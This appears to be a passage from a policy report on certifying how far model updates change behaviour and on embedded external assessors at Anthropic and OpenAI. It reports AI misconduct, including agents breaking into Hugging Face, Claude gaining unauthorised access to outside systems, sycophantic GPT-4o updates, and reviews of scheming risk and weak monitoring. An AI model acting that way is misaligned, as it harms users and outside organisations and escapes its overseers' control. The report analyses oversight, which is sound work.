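So 158 inputs without a change are enough to certify leakage under 5%. An update with higher true leakage would have at most a 5% chance of being certified.

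A tester who committed in advance to checking the results only once would need 59 inputs. Usama and Qadir also give a test that fixes the leakage limit beforehand and needs at most 72 inputs. Their main test takes longer but can certify whatever limit the evidence supports.

The test needs more inputs if the update leaks a little. A single changed decision raises the number from 158 to 210. For a limit of 2%, the test needs 451 inputs if no decisions change, and typically about 2,340 if the true leakage is 1%.

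A developer that trains several candidates and releases the best one also has more chances of a lucky result, so it must divide the accepted error, α, among them. With four candidates, α falls to 0.0125 for each, and the first certificate comes after 188 unchanged decisions.

This test needs few answers by the standards of AI testing. It can finish with a few hundred ungraded answers if the update leaks very little, whereas measuring a rise in bad answers from 2% to 4% takes over a thousand graded answers from each version.

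### What ordinary updates changed

Usama and Qadir used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas instead of real traffic. They treated the option letter a model ranked highest as its decision. The table shows three updates to Qwen and to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. All the updates used LoRA, the light form of fine-tuning.

| Model and update | Decisions changed inside the region | Leakage | Share of all changes inside the region | Leakage with anchoring |
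|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, news | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama, news | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | 2.7% |

Across all the ordinary updates of this kind, including repeat runs and other models, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. None of the six updates in the table could qualify for even a 5% certificate without anchoring, a training change that limits how far the new model moves from the old one. Few of the changed decisions came from random variation, because rerunning the old model with its questions grouped differently changed fewer than 1% of decisions.

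The news update leaked so much partly because the models learned to favor the letter C. In the training questions, science and technology was always option D and business always option C. More than four fifths of the changed decisions outside the region moved to option C, whatever the question was about. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama. A developer who tested only news questions would have seen the update work as intended and missed the problem.

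The experiment also tested whether leakage could be predicted. An AI judge that compared each question with the update's declared subject was about as good as guessing at identifying which other decisions would change. A trial run with a quarter of the training predicted these changes much better. Even with that forecast, a developer would have had to declare between 19% and 40% of its traffic to reduce leakage outside the declared region to 5%.

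This is a problem for any scheme that relies on the developer's description of an update, because a developer can be honest about the purpose of a change and still be wrong about its extent.

### Anchoring to the old model

The most effective remedy was anchoring. During training, the developer also shows the new model questions from outside the region and penalises it for moving away from the old model's answers:

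quantity to minimise = (error on the new task) + β × (average divergence from the old model)

The divergence measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets how much weight the divergence gets. The developer needs only the questions and the old model, not the right answers.

Anchoring reduced leakage by a factor of 3 to 14 in the updates in the table. Usama and Qadir chose six anchored candidates for certification, and all six passed at 5% after 200 to 1,750 questions. Llama's medical update needed a higher β to pass, which reduced its leakage to 2.5%. The researchers also retrained all six updates with new random seeds and tested them on questions held back until the end, and all six passed again.

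More familiar remedies did worse. For example, applying only a quarter of the news update cut the intended change from 83 percentage points to between 36 and 45, and still left too much leakage.

Anchoring preserved the large intended changes, but on Qwen it reduced a small medical improvement from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. It also works only if the anchor questions resemble the traffic the developer wants to protect. Anchoring on general chat text, for example, barely reduced leakage on multiple-choice questions. On Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, no version passed at 5% in most test runs.

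Changes can add up even when every update passes. Outside all the regions that a developer has declared, the total change since the first version can be as large as the sum of the leakage from each update. After four anchored updates in a row, the actual total was 4.3% on Qwen and 5.8% on Llama, compared with 19.0% and 41.1% without anchoring. But if each update were certified at 5%, the certificates would guarantee only that the total was below 25% after five updates, the number OpenAI counted for GPT-4o in its first year, and would guarantee nothing after twenty.

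### No certificate for open-ended chat

Usama and Qadir then gave the models 2,000 opening messages from real conversations with a chatbot. Since two long answers are rarely identical, another AI model judged whether their substance had changed.

| What the researchers compared with the old model's answers | Qwen: substance changed | Llama: substance changed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, with the messages grouped differently | 21.4% | 11.4% |
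| The same model with a tiny random change to its weights | 23.2% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary updates | 40.3–45.1% | 44.6–51.3% |
| Anchored updates | 23.3–28.5% | 27.6–39.5% |

The test certified no update at 5% or even 10%, and it didn't certify the original model without updates either. Small rounding differences can change one word early in a long answer, which then changes the rest of the answer. Anchored updates to Qwen gave results close to those of the tiny random change, so anchoring probably helps in chat too, but the test can't certify an effect smaller than the noise.

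The judge may also have added to the noise, since Usama and Qadir did not check its verdicts against human ones. They suggest either running models so that results are identical however requests are grouped, or certifying only the change beyond what a tiny random disturbance would cause. A company could run its model the first way for an audit even if that were too slow or expensive for everyday service.

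### What a regulator could accept now

A regulator could reasonably accept this kind of certificate for a tool that makes a definite decision about each input, such as software that sorts letters to a benefits office. The evidence comes from benchmark questions, not real letters, so the regulator should ask for a test on letters the office receives. The regulator would also have to decide whether 5% is strict enough. If the office receives 200,000 letters a year on subjects outside the declared region, a 5% certificate could allow the update to change where up to 10,000 of them are sent.

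An average can also hide a large change to a small group. In one experiment, an anchored update to Qwen changed only 5.3% of decisions outside its region overall, but around 90% of the decisions there about facts closely related to the facts it was meant to edit. If letters about disability made up 2% of the benefits office's other post, an update could change every decision about them and still pass a 5% limit. The regulator should therefore require separate certificates for the groups it most wants to protect.

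The regulator could receive the hash before training and choose the test sample itself, so the company couldn't pick convenient inputs. The hash should cover the leakage limit as well as the region. Usama and Qadir left the limit out of their hash and had to apply a stricter test to make up for it.

A certificate shows where a model's behaviour changed, but not whether the change was good. An update that made every decision inside its declared region worse could still pass. In the final round of tests, three updates received certificates although their intended medical improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Improvements outside the region count as leakage, so a developer that accidentally made its model fairer to applicants outside the region could fail. The regulator still needs a standard and ordinary tests to judge whether an update is an improvement.

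A certificate would currently be of little use for updates to a chatbot's values. OpenAI's April 2025 update was meant to improve GPT-4o's personality, which affects nearly every conversation. An accurate declaration would have covered almost all of ChatGPT's traffic, leaving little outside the declared region to test.

A narrower use may be possible if a tester turns conversations into yes-or-no decisions. Usama and Qadir checked whether models refused 720 unsafe requests and found that the medical updates changed 1.4% to 2.1% of those decisions, while rerunning the old model changed 0.3% to 1.0%. These rates are low enough to allow a 5% certificate. A regulator could similarly check whether each answer encourages a user to stop taking medicine, and require a company to show that an update meant for something else had not changed those decisions. Doing this on real conversations would again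 require the company's cooperation.

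## Independent assessors working inside AI companies

To check an update thoroughly, an outsider needs things only the company has, such as real conversations, earlier versions of the model and a record of what its staff changed. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few outside organisations access to internal material.

Both companies had promised this in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

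Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Some dangers arise while a company is still using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. The GPT-4o update shows why procedures matter, because the clearest warning came from testers whose doubts only OpenAI knew about.

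### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work with employee-like access. The team has six members. They use company laptops, offices and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

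METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but may not reveal what it removed. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

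With those tools, METR's team could presumably look up a change to a system prompt or a new round of post-training. But its work so far has concerned catastrophic risk, so a regulator couldn't count on it to notice that Claude had become more flattering.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can see checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data, test data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

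| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of its monitoring is planned | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests of models' alignment after post-training | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
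| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it is sending six people for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents presenting the case that a model is safe. They have to ask OpenAI for anything more and will publicly report what it refuses.

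Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles it published in September include having time to fix a problem before the public hears of it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it makes less sense when a chatbot is encouraging people to stop taking their medicine, because users could protect themselves if they knew.

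These pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but he suspects the company is retreating from its stronger pledge.

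### Would they notice a routine update?

OpenAI's first assessments focus on models in training and internal use. A small retraining of ChatGPT, or an edit to its system prompt, would normally fall outside that focus. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, so it could miss both kinds of update.

Transluce has the best chance of preventing another failure like the GPT-4o update, even if it never sees an update, because it is reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests. A reviewer doing this in early 2025 could have noticed that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. But the examples Transluce gives are deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer didn't intend. Sycophancy would qualify only if the reviewers treated it as a kind of manipulation. Transluce's list of materials also doesn't include system prompts.

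An assessor with the kind of access at xAI that METR has at Anthropic could check in a few minutes whether Grok's published prompt matches the one on the company's servers.

### What METR's reviews established

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new access. The reviewers had worked under earlier terms, though. They used only the internal version of the August risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

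Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do serious harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training.

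They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their access was modest, but it included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review offers little reassurance about a model's values, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can still mislead or flatter millions of people. Its main argument also gets weaker with each more capable version. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 after the date the assessment covers but before the review was published.

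Two METR publications of 5 November are a better test of deep access. They concern the use of AI to speed up AI research, which could lead companies to build dangerous models faster than they can control them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data.

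Readers can't check much of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore got conclusions from an assessor that had seen the evidence, but these would hardly be enough for a regulator that has to defend an order in court.

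An outside review can also prompt a company to search its own records again. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while collecting material for METR, its staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Six assessors could not read that many, so they would have to rely largely on the company's search tools or build their own.

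### Yearly audits and continuous access

METR's earlier reviews show how far a periodic check can fall behind. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Between that report and the review, all three changes that made Claude Code worse took effect and Anthropic corrected them. The review was not about Claude Code, but a review of updates on the same timetable would have come too late to help its users.

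The fullest proposal for outside checks is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (January 2026). Under it, auditors would have secure access to non-public information so they could verify companies' safety claims and judge their practices against standards. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves, ranging from an audit of limited duration (level 1) to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company (level 4). It recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

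Six weeks at OpenAI would be near the bottom of that scale. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to continuous, but a team that relies on the company's laptops, tools and goodwill is not well placed to catch a company determined to deceive it.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions explicitly and to lapse when a later change makes those assumptions false. If every finding assumed that the weights, prompt and filters stayed exactly the same, a company that changed one of them every three weeks would never have a valid audit for longer than that. A more useful audit would attach different conditions to different findings. A finding about a model's knowledge of biology could still hold after an edit that made its tone warmer, while a finding about flattery could not. Somebody would still need a reliable log of changes to know when a condition had failed.

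Suppose a company updates its chatbot every three weeks and an auditor tests the current version once a year. A fault that appears at a random time will go undetected for six months on average, and the company will ship eight or nine more updates in that time. Continuous access could reduce the delay to days if someone is looking for that kind of fault.

A yearly audit, like the one Illinois will require from 2028, is still useful for reviewing the company's decisions on all 17 updates, including whether it kept any promise to let testers block a launch. Auditors who visit once a year are also less likely to become friends with the people they check.

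METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies, including how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had released a new model, so its timing doesn't depend on what a company chooses to call a release. These periodic assessments don't replace a check at the time of an update.

METR's team of six could run a narrow check on every update at one company, but it would have little time left for the catastrophic risks it was brought in to assess. The Future Society's figures work out to about 21 updates a year per company. At ten person-weeks each, testing all of them would take 210 person-weeks, and six people working 45 weeks a year have 270.

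### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to placing resident government examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is fair with regard to daily access. Someone who works in the building, uses the internal tools and talks to staff will learn things that no written request would reveal.

METR has less authority than a bank's examiners, who work for the government and whom the bank can't remove. Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes and that METR has no enforceable powers beyond its right to publish. If METR found that an update had made Claude dangerous, it could tell the public, subject to redactions, but it could not order Anthropic to withdraw the update. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies'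 decisions.

Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges adds that METR received $10 million through a programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. An accounting firm with comparable ties would probably have to decline to audit those companies.

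These are reasonable worries, but METR's published work suggests that it can criticise Anthropic. It rejected the reasoning in one risk report and called another far from adequate, and Anthropic still held a veto when METR made the second criticism. METR also has other sources of money, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto. Under the new terms, expelling METR over a bad review would embarrass Anthropic. But embarrassment is a weaker restraint than a law, and it may not be enough when billions of dollars depend on a launch.

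Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work because it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that a company might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

METR, which has about 35 staff according to Gyges, now works inside both companies, so if it tends to overlook a certain kind of fault, both could miss it. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming another evaluator. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

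A bank examiner's findings go to an authority that can act on them. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its terms do not provide for giving a copy to any government. METR has links with AISI, the EU's AI Office and a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST, but these do not entitle officials to see what METR sees at Anthropic. Officials will mostly read the same redacted reports as everyone else. The AI Office could try to use its power to demand more information from the companies. American states would probably need a subpoena.

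### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 8 October, the three denied misconduct in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

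OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information was involved.

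Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

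Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. OpenAI has an interest in enforcing confidentiality, and no company would admit assessors if its staff could pass them anything they liked. But the three researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals was discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know exactly what was prohibited will probably avoid sharing some things that are allowed.

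OpenAI's November agreements specify more clearly whom assessors can talk to. Apollo Research can speak freely with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. Approved employees know that they are allowed to talk, but an employee with a complaint about management may not want management to arrange the meeting.

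Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz. If someone who tested GPT-4o in April 2025 had told an assessor that the model felt slightly off, there might have been no document to support the remark. If OpenAI had then declined to confirm it, the assessor could have reported only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the assessor's conclusions.
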